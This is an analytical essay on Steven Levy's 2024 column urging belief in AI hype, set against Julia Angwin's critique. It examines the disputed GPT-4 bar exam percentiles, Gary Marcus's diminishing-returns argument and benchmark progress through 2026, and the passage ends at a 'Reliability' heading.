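# Steven Levy's 2024 column "It's Time to Believe the AI Hype"

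## The column, its author and its claim

"It's Time to Believe the AI Hype" is a column by the American technology journalist Steven Levy, which WIRED magazine ran in May 2024 in Plaintext, his regular slot. Levy argued that generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, sound or code in response to a request, was improving so fast that readers should take the largest claims about it seriously. He was also responding to "Press Pause on the Silicon Valley Hype Machine", an essay that Julia Angwin, an investigative reporter who founded the news organisation Proof News, had published in The New York Times that same week.

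This account of the column relies on passages that others quoted or reported, chiefly M.G. Siegler in *The Overwhelming Chaos of AI is Underwhelming* and Angwin, who spoke to Micah Loewinger in *How Tech Journalists Are Fueling the AI Hype Machine*, a public radio segment from later that month.

Hype here means promotional claims about a technology that go beyond what anyone has shown it can do. A claim can stop being hype within a few years if evidence for it emerges. The chatbots in dispute, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, run on large language models (LLMs), which companies train on large amounts of text to predict what comes next.

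One could find the technology impressive and the product poor. *AI Snake Oil*, an excerpt in Stanford Social Innovation Review from a book by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, calls generative AI's progress "genuine and remarkable" but describes it as a product that is "immature, unreliable, and prone to misuse". Much of the disagreement between Levy and Angwin is about which of these judgments should determine what a reader believes.

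### Levy's record before 2024

Levy was born in Philadelphia in 1951 and had been writing about computers for more than forty years when the column ran. In 1981 Rolling Stone assigned him an article on computer hackers, which he expanded into *Hackers: Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984), a chronicle of the early computer underground. There he set out what he called the hacker ethic, which holds that nobody should lock information away and that people should use it to improve life. *Artificial Life* (1992) is about researchers trying to create lifelike behaviour in software, so AI was not a new subject for him in 2024. He joined Newsweek as a technology writer and senior editor in 1995 and has worked for WIRED since 2008. Two of his later books, *In the Plex* (2011) and *Facebook: The Inside Story* (2020), are long accounts of Google and Facebook based on his reporting.

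Signs of Levy's enthusiasm for technology are easy to find. The subtitle of his 1994 book on the Macintosh calls it "the Computer That Changed Everything". In July 2004 he wrote the Newsweek cover story that revealed a new iPod before Apple announced it, and two years later he published a book about the iPod, *The Perfect Thing*. In 2007 he was one of four journalists who received the first iPhone from Apple to review before its release. This is weak evidence, because publishers help choose titles and early access reflects Apple's press strategy as much as Levy's judgement. The Macintosh, the iPod and the iPhone also turned out to matter a great deal, so being excited about them did not necessarily mean being taken in by hype.

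Levy's record on AI is thinner. He covered the 1997 chess match in which IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov, in a Newsweek story with the cover line "The Brain's Last Stand". He brought this up himself in a September 2025 podcast interview (TWiT, *Intelligent Machines 838 transcript*, 2025). He recalled that people had thought the match "answered things", and gave it as an example of the goalposts for AI moving. His remark is a mild caution against reading too much into a machine's victory, but he made it sixteen months after the column.

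Levy's doubts in that interview concern the industry. He told the hosts that the ideals that drew him to the field had faded over the previous decade, particularly at the bigger companies. He also described himself as a little more sympathetic to Silicon Valley than most of his colleagues on the council of the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation involved in lawsuits against AI companies. He said he abstains from the council's votes on those suits because he reports on the defendants. Both remarks help in judging where he stands, but they are his own description of himself in 2025.

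No source used here documents Levy doubting AI before May 2024. The only hint that he was a sceptic who finally gave in is the phrase "It's Time" in the title, which is not enough to show that he was.

### The week of 13 May 2024

On Monday 13 May OpenAI announced GPT-4o, a model that takes in text, sound, images and video and can produce text, sound and images. The demonstration that drew the most attention was a spoken conversation. ChatGPT already had a voice mode, but it used three models in sequence. One turned speech into text, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 wrote a reply, and another turned the reply into speech. With GPT-4 this took 5.4 seconds on average, and the transcription lost tone of voice, background noise and the presence of a second speaker. According to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024), GPT-4o is a single network trained to handle sound directly, and it replies in 320 milliseconds on average,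 about as fast as a person.

Hardly anyone could try the new voice mode at launch. OpenAI began releasing a version that day that took text and images and replied in text, while the voice mode was to reach some paying subscribers "in the coming weeks". The developer Simon Willison, who called the voice demonstration "very science fiction", could test only the text and image version at launch. His first impression was that it was notably faster than GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's previous best model.

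"Faster" was a fair summary of the change for text. OpenAI claimed that GPT-4o matched GPT-4 Turbo on English text and code, at half the price to developers and twice the speed, and was clearly better in other languages and at understanding images and sound. The bigger change was for people using ChatGPT for free, who had been on the weaker GPT-3.5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users* sets out that they would now get a GPT-4-level model that could search the web, analyse data and read uploaded files, until they hit a usage limit and dropped back to GPT-3.5. More than a hundred million people were using ChatGPT every week, so this greatly changed what an ordinary person would find on opening a chatbot.

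Early reactions to GPT-4o depended on whether people were looking at the demonstration or at what OpenAI released. Meyer (2024), describing the demonstration in *OpenAI’s leap forward in human-like AI assistants underscores Apple’s growing peril*, wrote that GPT-4o seemed set to be the first model to come across like a human in spoken conversation, but also found the persona "cloyingly over-familiar". Julia Angwin (2024), in her 15 May newsletter *AI is Not Living Up to Its Hype*, called GPT-4o "a rather routine update to make ChatGPT cheaper and faster". That phrase fits most of what OpenAI released on the day of the demonstration, at least for people who were already paying.

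Google held its developer conference, I/O, on the Tuesday and Wednesday. Its counterpart to the OpenAI voice demonstration was Project Astra, which Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, introduced as a "universal AI agent". *Google unveils Project Astra chatbot tech and brings ‘AI overview’ to search* (Jones, 2024) describes the video, in which a user points a phone camera at the surroundings and asks what neighbourhood this is, or where the glasses went. In this report, an AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a code editor. Answering questions about a camera feed is impressive but doesn't really fit that definition, so the word "agent" was already being used for technology that fell short of it.

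Astra had also not been released. Google said the technology would come to its Gemini app later in the year, and *100 things we announced at I/O 2024*, Google's own list, puts it under "our vision for the future of AI assistants" (McHugh-Johnson, 2024). Much of that list is in the future tense. Veo, a video generator, had a waiting list, and the image generator Imagen 3 went to "Trusted Testers". Paying Gemini subscribers did get a model that could process a 1,500-page PDF.

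AI Overviews, which puts a machine-written answer in the search results, was the only AI product that Google released to everyone in the United States that week. Within days, Loewinger reported, some users had received advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza. The advice seemed to come from Reddit and the satirical site The Onion.

People noticed at once that the products fell short of the stage demonstrations. *The hype is so loud we can’t appreciate the magic*, a blog post from 16 May, collects some of the complaints. Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, had quickly found trick questions that GPT-4o got wrong. Alex Cranz of The Verge pointed out that during the keynote Google had put "check responses for accuracy" in tiny grey type beneath nearly every new AI tool. A few days later, in Nawaz, Hudgins and Merchant's broadcast *Tech companies unveil rapid AI advancements sparking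 wonder and concern*, The Verge's editor in chief, Nilay Patel, said that the chatbots' command of language had advanced enormously but their accuracy had not improved nearly as much.

Angwin's essay, published by Wednesday 15 May, argued that AI was too often buggy and unreliable to be useful. Levy replied almost immediately. Siegler places the column "late last week", and Angwin complained about it on the radio the week after the OpenAI launch, so it was published between Thursday 16 May and Saturday 18 May.

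### The argument, reconstructed

The following reconstruction of Levy's case draws on passages that others have quoted from the column and on Siegler's and Angwin's reports. Levy does not set out his case as a list in any of those passages.

1. AI models already do things that computers could not do until recently.
2. The models are still improving.
3. A technology that is both new in this way and still improving will change a great deal.
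4. So the large claims about AI deserve belief.

Levy supports the claim about present abilities with a joke about a talking dog, aimed at Angwin's complaint that GPT-4 had done worse on the bar exam than OpenAI said. The dispute was over a percentile, the share of a comparison group that a score equals or beats, which changes when the group changes. Levy replied that quibbling over the score misses the marvel: "when dogs talk, we're talking Biblical disruption." The claim is well supported even without the exam, since no one in 2021 could buy a machine that holds a spoken conversation at human speed.

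Levy supports the premise that models will keep improving with a rhetorical question, which Siegler quotes: "Do you think that future models will do worse on the law exams?" Angwin also read the column this way, telling Loewinger that its argument was basically that she would turn out wrong "because it will all get better". Levy's version of the premise is very hard to deny, since hardly anyone expected models to get worse. But his argument also needs them to improve by enough, and at the things that matter. Diminishing returns could undermine it, if each new model or each added unit of computing and data brought smaller gains in ability, with a plateau as the extreme case. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was arguing that year that something like diminishing returns had set in.

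GPT-4o doesn't clearly support either view. It was clearly better than the previous model at sound, images and languages other than English, and it was cheaper. On English text and code, OpenAI reported that it matched the previous model. People who cared about price and reach saw a leap that week, but those who cared about whether the answers were right, as Angwin did, could reasonably say they were still waiting for one. A benchmark, a fixed set of questions or tasks used to score and compare models, would only partly settle the disagreement, because a model can score higher on a test and stay just as unreliable at somebody's actual job.

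The step from AI's abilities to its consequences is the most important part of the argument and the least supported. Calling a technology transformative means claiming that it changes work and daily life at least as much as the internet did, and no test score establishes that. According to Siegler's report, Levy offers a precedent. He suggested that Angwin's essay could end up as this generation's version of "Why the Web Won't Be Nirvana", Clifford Stoll's 1995 argument that the internet was a passing fad.

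It's a good jab but weak evidence, since we remember Stoll precisely because he was wrong. Siegler himself mentions a case that went the other way: Web3, the attempt to rebuild the internet around cryptocurrency, where the doubters did rather well. He calls the comparison with AI lazy, arguing that Web3 was largely driven by the chance to make quick money. Perhaps so, but then we need a reason to group AI with the internet rather than with Web3. The available reasons, that AI already does remarkable things and keeps improving, are the premises we started with. Stoll's mistake shows that confident dismissal can go badly wrong, but we can't tell from it how often confident belief does.

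### What Levy was not committed to

The title makes it easy to read too much into the argument. Taken literally, with hype defined as above, "believe the hype" is an instruction to believe claims before the evidence is in. The reconstructed argument is more sensible because, in it, evidence for the large claim already exists, in which case the claim isn't hype.

AI could change the world even if some AI companies' promises are false. Google could ship Astra late, or never, and OpenAI could inflate an exam result, without preventing that change. Railways changed the world despite a great deal of fraudulent stock. Angwin told Loewinger that "it will all get better" is "the company's argument too". She is right, and that is a good reason to check the argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

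Human-level AI, often called artificial general intelligence (AGI), is a separate matter, and Levy does not say in the quoted passages that it is close. He told the TWiT hosts in 2025 that AGI is difficult even to define. Siegler, who agreed with the column, suspected that AGI might be a distraction and might never fully arrive. *The hype is so loud we can’t appreciate the magic* predicts that AGI will not arrive anytime soon and that GPT-5 will disappoint, but also that modest, narrow uses of LLMs will "remake so much". Its author thought less hype was the way to achieve this, so one can accept most of Levy's premises and still reject his headline.

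Whether AI will be good for people is a separate question from whether its effects will be large. "Biblical disruption" is not obviously praise. Someone who expected AI to wipe out entry-level jobs, automate malicious hacking and let students skip the learning they pay for would have good reason to believe the large claims about it. Levy listed all three among his own worries in 2025.

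## GPT-4's bar exam score and the talking dog

### Angwin's case

Angwin (2024) began *Press Pause on the Silicon Valley Hype Machine* with an open letter from the year before, in which leading researchers asked for a six-month pause in building larger AI systems for fear they would become too powerful. Angwin thought the pressing worry in 2024 was instead whether AI is "too stupid and unreliable to be useful". She compared it to a bad intern whose work is so unreliable that it is often easier to do the job yourself.

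She acknowledged that AI had mastered some tasks in the past ten years, such as identifying images, writing coherent sentences and transcribing audio, and that models can often prepare a decent first draft. But correcting the draft took her almost as long as doing the work herself. She suspected that generative AI might end up like the Roomba, a robot vacuum cleaner that does a passable job when you are home alone but not when you are expecting guests. In that case, society would have used tens of billions of dollars, a lot of electricity and a generation of scientific talent to get slightly better "mediocre email writing".

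The bar exam takes up only a couple of sentences in Angwin's essay. She used it to show that companies inflate their achievements, alongside Google's claim to have discovered more than two million new chemical compounds with AI. (Materials chemists who re-examined that claim found "scant evidence" of compounds that were new, credible and useful.) Her evidence that AI is unreliable was separate, and included research in which AI struggled with simple questions about law, medicine and voting. Most of that case would still hold if she had been wrong about the bar exam.

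### OpenAI's claim

Many US states use the Uniform Bar Exam to decide who may practise law. It has 400 marks, half for 200 multiple-choice questions and half for written answers. In most of these states, 270 is a pass.

*GPT Takes the Bar Exam* (2022) reported that GPT-3.5 correctly answered 50.3% of a practice set of the exam's multiple-choice questions, when guessing would get 25%. Its authors expected an LLM to pass that half of the exam in the near future, and one did about three months later. In March 2023, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* gave GPT-4 a score of 298 on a simulated exam, "around the top 10% of test takers". GPT-3.5 had scored 213, which OpenAI put at about the 10th percentile. OpenAI said it reported the lower end of each exam's percentile range to be conservative.

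In the same document, OpenAI warned that GPT-4 was "not fully reliable" because it made up facts and made reasoning errors. Angwin later complained of the same weakness. Illinois Institute of Technology, where one of the professors had helped run the simulated exam, was less careful. Its press release, *GPT-4 Passes the Bar Exam*, credited the model with performing "complex legal tasks on par with or better than humans". An exam score can't establish that a model does legal work that well.

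### One score, four percentiles

Eric Martínez, then a doctoral student at MIT, tried to find out where the 90th percentile came from. As Martínez (2024) explains in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, OpenAI cited no source for it, and the organisation that writes the exam does not release percentiles. The best clue was a footnote in a draft paper by the researchers who had run the exam for OpenAI. It said they had used a chart "from a recent exam administration". The best-known charts online came from Illinois, which used to publish them for its own, very similar exam. Illinois held that exam every February and July, and the two charts put GPT-4's score at very different percentiles.

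On the February 2019 chart, 300 is at the 90th percentile, so GPT-4's 298 comes close. But most people who take the exam in February are trying again after failing in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 people were repeating the exam and 284 were taking it for the first time. The median score on the Illinois charts is about 264 in February, which would fail in most states, and about 282 in July. Among July takers, 298 is only at about the 68th percentile.

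The July group still includes people who have failed before, about 23% of takers nationally. Martínez wanted to compare GPT-4 with first-time takers alone, but nobody publishes a chart for them, so he estimated one. He assumed their scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, with a mean of 287.6, twice the official multiple-choice mean for first-timers. He calculated the standard deviation from New York's pass mark and pass rate, using σ = (x − μ) / z, where x is the pass mark, μ is the mean and z is how many standard deviations the pass mark is from the mean, based on the share of people who failed. GPT-4 is at about the 62nd percentile on this curve.

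Finally, he removed everyone who scored below 270, to compare GPT-4 with people who had passed. The paper's abstract and discussion put GPT-4 at about the 48th percentile of this group, but the results section and two of the tables put it at about the 45th. The paper's other figures support the 45th. About 31% of first-timers score below 270 and about 62% score below GPT-4, so 69% pass and 31% pass with a lower score than GPT-4, which is 45% of those who pass. Another of Martínez's tables gives the 48th percentile for a score of 300. So 45 seems right for GPT-4's actual score and 48 for a slightly higher one, though Martínez doesn't explain the mismatch. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), a later paper on training models for the exam, cites 45.

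These are Martínez's estimates for the whole exam and for each half:

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Written answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| February takers | about 90th | 95th | 69th |
| July takers | 68th | 86th | 48th |
| First-time takers | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th (48th in the abstract) | 69th | 15th |

Angwin's 48th percentile compares GPT-4 with people who passed the exam. Her essay doesn't name the group, an awkward omission in a complaint about a misleading percentile. She did tell Loewinger on the radio that the comparison was with people who "had passed it at the regular rate". But she also said that Martínez "basically reran the test", which is misleading. He reran only the multiple-choice half, where GPT-4 got 75.6% of answers right, compared with 75.7% in the original study. The percentile fell because he changed the comparison group.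 Live Science's *GPT-4 didn't ace the bar exam after all, MIT research suggests* wrongly gives the 48th percentile as the result against first-time takers.

Martínez had more serious doubts about the written half. The original graders were lawyers, but they did not report any training in marking the bar exam. They compared GPT-4's answers with sample good answers from Maryland instead of using the official marking guidelines, and they did not grade blind at first. If the graders gave nine points too many, GPT-4's written score would fall to the 24th percentile among first-timers and below the 5th among people who passed. GPT-4 would still have passed the exam with a total score of 289.

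According to VnExpress's 2023 news report *Stellar or so-so?*, the original researchers rejected Martínez's conclusion about the percentile. OpenAI responded to Live Science by pointing to an appendix, where the relevant line only names the groups that ran the exam.

OpenAI's claim was misleading, though not strictly false. A score of 298 beats nearly 90% of a real group of test takers, but few readers would have guessed that most of that group had already failed the exam. OpenAI's supposedly conservative figure also matches the highest of the four percentiles. Angwin used the comparison least flattering to GPT-4, which is defensible because Martínez considers it the most accurate for judging how GPT-4 compares with an actual lawyer.

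Angwin told Loewinger that the correction came out a year after the claim. The journal article did, but Martínez posted *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2023) as a working paper on 18 May 2023, two months after OpenAI's announcement. Reporters who repeated the 90th-percentile claim after that could have found the paper.

### Testing the analogy

Levy wrote that he admired Angwin as a reporter but was "baffled" that she would try to debunk AI with this analysis. In the passage that Siegler quotes, he compares her to someone whose friend takes them to a comedy club to see a talking dog. The dog performs a short set with perfect diction, and the guest complains, "The jokes bombed!"

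The joke is a good answer to anyone who thinks GPT-4 was unimpressive, and Martínez's figures make it stronger. He estimates that among first-time test takers, GPT-3.5 scored at about the 2nd percentile and GPT-4 at the 62nd. Among people who passed, GPT-3.5 was at the 0th percentile. Martínez called the improvement impressive, arguably more so than OpenAI's own numbers had suggested. Levy also understood that GPT-4's 48th percentile was relative to people who passed. He pointed out that they had spent three years in classes and months studying for the exam, so outscoring nearly half of them was hardly a failure.

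But Angwin's complaint was that the achievement had been inflated. Suppose a poster outside the club had promised a dog funnier than 90% of comedians. A customer could fairly object to the poster, and pointing out that the dog can talk wouldn't answer the objection. If a company exaggerates its best-known result, readers have reason to discount the next one, even if the product is remarkable.

The analogy also leaves out reliability. People go to see a talking dog because it talks, so the quality of its jokes hardly matters. But by May 2024 OpenAI was selling GPT-4 as a tool for work, and a lawyer who relies on it needs the answer to be right. It was astonishing that a machine could write the exam's legal essays at all, but those essays ranked below about 85% of the ones written by people who passed. That ranking should matter more than the achievement to someone deciding whether to use GPT-4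 now, though less to someone wondering where the technology is heading.

Levy's prediction that later models would not do worse on law exams came true. In *Are LLMs Court-Ready?* (2025), a study of Indian legal exams, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the top human scores on all four objective exams. On the written papers, excluding the drafting paper, all five graders gave Gemini a lower total than the human answers, by 9 to 50 marks. GPT-4 had shown the same weakness in writing, at a lower level of performance.

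### Does passing the exam predict legal work?

There are good reasons to doubt it. Martínez notes that the Uniform Bar Exam covers general principles rather than the law of any particular state, and that practising lawyers don't spend their days answering multiple-choice questions. A model trained on an enormous amount of text also has, in effect, reference material that human candidates can't use during the exam.

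Exam questions leave out much of a lawyer's job, too. *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026) argues that the usual legal benchmarks give models material that a lawyer has already worked into a clear legal question. A good score may therefore be a reasonable guide to how well a model will serve a lawyer, but not to how well it will serve someone without one. Results from China fit this. In *LexRubric* (2026), most of the strong models did better on judicial exam questions than on legal consultation, where people describe their problems at greater length and the model has to work out what they need.

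The most useful recent test is *Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026), which gave thirteen models 413 questions about US law. Practising attorneys wrote the questions around new sets of facts, and each took about four hours of attorney time to prepare. The models could search the web and a database of court opinions. The attorneys also listed what a correct answer to each question had to contain, about nine items on average. An answer counted as correct only if it had all of them and its citations checked out.

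The best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, was fully correct on 42.9% of the questions, although it earned about 85% of the available partial credit. The gap arises because small chances of error add up. A model with an independent 90% chance of meeting each of nine requirements will meet all nine only about 39% of the time. The errors were often serious, with 29.5% of answers across all the models missing at least one of the most heavily weighted requirements, such as the central legal conclusion. Another 4.3% met every requirement but had a bad citation.

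When the researchers took away the search tools, Opus 4.8 fell to 8.7%. This result is the study's most relevant to the bar exam, because a closed-book exam mainly tests what someone can do from memory, and the best model could do very little of a research task from memory alone.

Levy could reply that these models are still improving quickly. On 5 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Vals AI's leaderboard for its *Legal Research Bench* (2026) with 55.8%. The leaderboard percentages are consistent with a subset of 208 questions that the company keeps for testing, so the comparison with 42.9% is rough. Angwin could reply that the best research assistant available still gets something wrong in more than four answers out of ten.

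It is less clear that a human would do better. Drozdov and colleagues don't report how lawyers score on their questions, and few people could meet nine requirements every time. Even the attorneys who checked the grading agreed with each other on only about 83% of items. An earlier Vals AI study did include lawyers, and the AI tools' research was more accurate than theirs, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). Vals AI cautioned that the study covered only general legal research, not work such as drafting pleadings. Still, the result is a problem for the "bad intern" comparison, because an assistant can make many mistakes and still make fewer than the person it is helping.

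Much then depends on how long it takes to find the mistakes. Drozdov and colleagues argue that a partly correct answer does not have partial value in legal research, since one missed exception can change the conclusion. That seems too strict for a lawyer who would check every authority anyway and welcome a head start. It seems about right for someone without a lawyer, who can't tell which part of the answer is wrong.

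## Whether progress had levelled off

Levy answered Angwin by pointing to future models, so the strength of his reply depended on how likely they were to be much better. In the spring of 2024 there was a serious argument that they would not be. One of its main advocates was Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, who had been writing since 2022 that deep learning, the technique behind LLMs, was "hitting a wall". This section uses him as the example of that view, though Levy does not mention him in any of the passages that others have quoted.

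### The case for a plateau

In *Evidence that LLMs are reaching a point of diminishing returns*, published a month before the column, Marcus disputed the business professor Ethan Mollick's claim that the capabilities of LLMs were doubling every 5 to 14 months. The study Mollick cited had instead found that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance was halving about every eight months. That makes a given model cheaper to build, but it doesn't show that models are becoming more capable.

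Marcus wanted a measure of ability with a long history, so he chose MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects. Scores rose enormously from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4. They rose only a little from GPT-4 to the newest GPT-4 Turbo, thirteen months later.

Marcus conceded that a test marked out of 100 has a ceiling, a problem statisticians call restriction of range. No model can go from 85 to 115, and since benchmarks are imperfect, he thought the practical limit might be 95. A five-point gain also removes a larger share of a model's errors near the top of the scale. Going from 40% to 45% removes a twelfth of them, while going from 85% to 90% removes a third. Marcus's gut feeling was that the models hadn't yet reached MMLU's real ceiling, but he looked for a test with more room for improvement.

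Marcus looked at Connections, a New York Times game in which players sort sixteen words into four groups of four. He guessed that bright people get 90% or more. Lech Mazur had turned the puzzles into a benchmark, and in his first results, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 4.2% and GPT-4 Turbo scored 31.0%. When Marcus plotted Mazur's scores, he saw the same pattern as before, with a big gain up to GPT-4 and a modest one from there to two versions of GPT-4 Turbo. A ceiling on scores couldn't explain the smaller gain.

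Marcus also noted that five to seven recent models roughly matched GPT-4 and none was clearly ahead. The made-up facts and silly mistakes he had complained about in 2022 were still there. If they persisted, he wrote, LLMs might never be "ready for prime time".

### Why thirteen months was too short

This was mostly right as a description of the recent past. The research group Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In its 2026 figures, GPT-4 scores 126.2 and the April 2024 version of GPT-4 Turbo scores 127.6. That is very little progress in more than a year, and the margins of error are wide enough that there may have been none.

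But a single pause doesn't establish a trend. The slowdown on both of Marcus's tests rested on versions of GPT-4 Turbo, an update to GPT-4. OpenAI had taken over a year to get from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and almost three to get from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Comparing an update with a full generation will probably show a slowdown even if underlying progress is steady. Marcus suspected that GPT-4 Turbo was a failed attempt at GPT-5, which would make the comparison fairer, but he offered no evidence for this. He did call the MMLU plot "tentative evidence".

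His point about rivals has held up worst. GPT-4 led the ECI for about a year, and Epoch AI finds that no model since has led for much more than three months. So rivals stayed close to the leader, and over the same period the best models improved faster than before. Rivals catching up quickly hurts a company's profits, as Marcus has also argued, but it isn't a sign that progress has stopped.

In one sense, diminishing returns were never in dispute. The pseudonymous writer Gwern noted in a comment on an Econlib (2024) post that November that researchers had measured them extensively and used the resulting power laws to forecast and design LLMs. Under such a law, computing power must be multiplied by a fixed factor each time a model's prediction error is cut by a given fraction, so each step takes far more computing power than the last. Progress can continue as long as somebody pays for that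 computing power or finds a better method.

### What GPT-4o could prove

In May, Marcus's *GPT-4o hot take* praised the new model's speech and argued that OpenAI would have shown GPT-5 if it had one. He presumed that the company had turned to new features because it didn't know how to produce another big gain in ability. He added that each further day without a GPT-5-level model from anyone was evidence of diminishing returns. That is true only if such a model should have appeared by then, and there was little reason to expect one within fourteen months of GPT-4's release.

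GPT-4o was evidence that progress on reasoning in English had paused. OpenAI claimed only to have matched GPT-4 Turbo there, and tests by others show similar results. In Mazur's *NYT Connections LLM Benchmark*, which uses 436 puzzles, GPT-4 Turbo scored 28.3 and a later version of GPT-4o scored 27.9. GPT-4o is about one point ahead on the ECI.

The voice mode let people use a model when typing was awkward, but speaking fluently doesn't make a model more accurate. The lower price is more interesting because, unless OpenAI was accepting a smaller margin, it had found a way to run an equally able model with less computing. The study Mollick had misread was measuring something closer to this kind of efficiency. Greater efficiency doesn't itself make a model more able, but a developer can use the savings to run more computing for each answer, and four months later OpenAI released a model that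 relied on this extra computing.

### Reasoning models

OpenAI released o1-preview, one of the first reasoning models, on 12 September 2024. Developers train these models by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, to work through a problem in many written steps before replying. o1-preview scored 87.1 on Mazur's 436 Connections puzzles. Marcus had picked Connections five months earlier because the models had so much room to improve at it.

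The model may have seen the solutions in training, so Mazur ran a separate test on only the newest 100 puzzles in an extended version of the benchmark. A stronger model in the series, o1-pro, scored 81.5% on them, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain most of the jump.

The broader index moved too:

| Model | Released | ECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 |
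| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 128.8 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 |

Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. The scale depends on which benchmarks Epoch AI includes and how it combines them, so a point isn't a fixed amount of ability.

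Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) looked for an acceleration in four measures, including the ECI. The researchers fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure and tested how well each predicted later scores. Progress had clearly sped up on the ECI and two other measures. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The line for reasoning models started higher and rose two to three times as fast. The fourth measure, WeirdML V2, which gives a model five attempts at writing code without outside tools, showed no acceleration. It had only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change would have been hard to detect.

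The three measures that showed faster progress focus heavily on mathematics and programming. In those fields a computer can check the answer, so developers can train a model on a huge number of automatically graded attempts. Epoch AI warns that models may not have improved as fast at tasks that are hard to check.

Another Epoch AI analysis, with data up to December 2025, dates the acceleration to April 2024, the month of Marcus's post. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact month, but Marcus was writing at the end of a lull, and models without reasoning also began improving faster that year. By October 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet had reached 134.3, almost seven points above GPT-4 Turbo.

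### Marcus's later posts and GPT-5

Marcus disagreed, and in November 2024 he declared in *CONFIRMED* that his April argument had been right. He quoted the investor Marc Andreessen's remark that adding more chips was no longer bringing the same improvement in intelligence, and a journalist's report that OpenAI's next model, Orion, showed GPT improvements slowing. Marcus did not mention o1-preview, which had been out for two months.

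OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5. It had no reasoning training, and its ECI score was 137.6, about five points below o1's. Marcus therefore had a point about one method, because simply making models bigger was improving them less than the new reasoning training was. But it is hard to call this a plateau, since GPT-4.5 still scored 11 points above GPT-4.

That same month, Marcus (2025) restated the claim in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now* as "pure scaling has failed to produce AGI". This is much easier to defend than the April post, because models can improve very quickly and still fall short of human-level AI. It is also close to what he had argued in 2022, so he hadn't invented a new position to escape the evidence. Still, anyone who read the April post as a forecast that LLMs would stop getting much better got the wrong idea.

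GPT-5 seemed to vindicate Marcus when it arrived in August 2025. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had likened using it to talking to a PhD-level expert. Marcus, in *GPT-5*, called it "overdue, overhyped and underwhelming" and reported that people were posting examples of its ridiculous errors within hours. About 3,000 users petitioned to bring back an older model. On the betting site Polymarket, the odds that OpenAI would have the best model at the end of the month fell from 75% to 14% in an hour. The writer Cal Newport, in *What if AI Doesn’t Get Much Better Than This?*, judged GPT-5 marginally better than earlier models for some uses and worse for others.

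Part of the trouble was that "GPT-5" referred to several models. Willison (2025) quoted Mollick's complaint that unless people paid and knew which version to choose, they sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst.

People were also comparing GPT-5 with models only months old. On the ECI it was three points above o3, which OpenAI had released in April, and 24 points above GPT-4. OpenAI had already released much of that improvement in models with other names. If it had released nothing in between, GPT-5 would probably have seemed like the leap people were waiting for.

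In the same post, Marcus explained what he meant by hitting a wall: "Real progress on some dimensions, but stuck in place on others." By that definition, AI could have hit a wall and still be making the progress Levy described, but it's hard to think of a test score that would count against Marcus's claim.

### The evidence of 2026

By April 2026 Marcus himself was describing a large advance, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*. He credited the conventional program around the LLM, which leaked source code showed to contain a big set of if-then rules with 486 branch points. He argued that Anthropic had combined neural networks with older, rule-based AI, as he had long recommended. The rules can't explain the jump on Connections, where there was no coding agent around the model, though they may well matter a great deal for an agent.

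Scores also kept rising after GPT-5. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan and colleagues, 2025) introduced questions from many disciplines that researchers designed to be very hard for AI, and the best model at the time scored 8%. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2% for its newest model in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. That model used tools, so comparing the two scores overstates the gain. A fairer comparison is with Claude Fable 5, which also used tools and scored 64.5% in June 2026, according to the benchmark-tracking site AI Stats. The newer model's score is almost ten points higher, five months later.

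The most striking result of the year came in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Anthropic's models, proved a generalised version of the Riemann hypothesis. The original hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns where a particular function equals zero, which is closely tied to how the prime numbers are distributed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the proof at 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. ("Stochastic parrots" is an old insult for LLMs, which Aaronson used sarcastically.) At dinner the night before, someone had asked Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away.

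Marcus (2026), in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, called the result "truly, genuinely amazing". He also stressed that Alpöge, an exceptionally talented mathematician, had guided the models for months, and that the result did not mean AGI had arrived. Both points are fair, and they limit what we can conclude from the proof about AI working alone. They don't support the plateau argument much, because it is very hard to believe that GPT-4 Turbo could have reached this result with any amount of guidance.

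Marcus (2026) had raised a better doubt in October, about an earlier batch of results from OpenAI. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao*, he thought the system behind them might be a real step towards AGI, or might just be a clever use of automatic proof-checking with "no generality whatsoever". OpenAI had published too little about its methods for him to tell which. His doubt is a stronger form of Epoch AI's worry about checkable tasks.

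### Reliability

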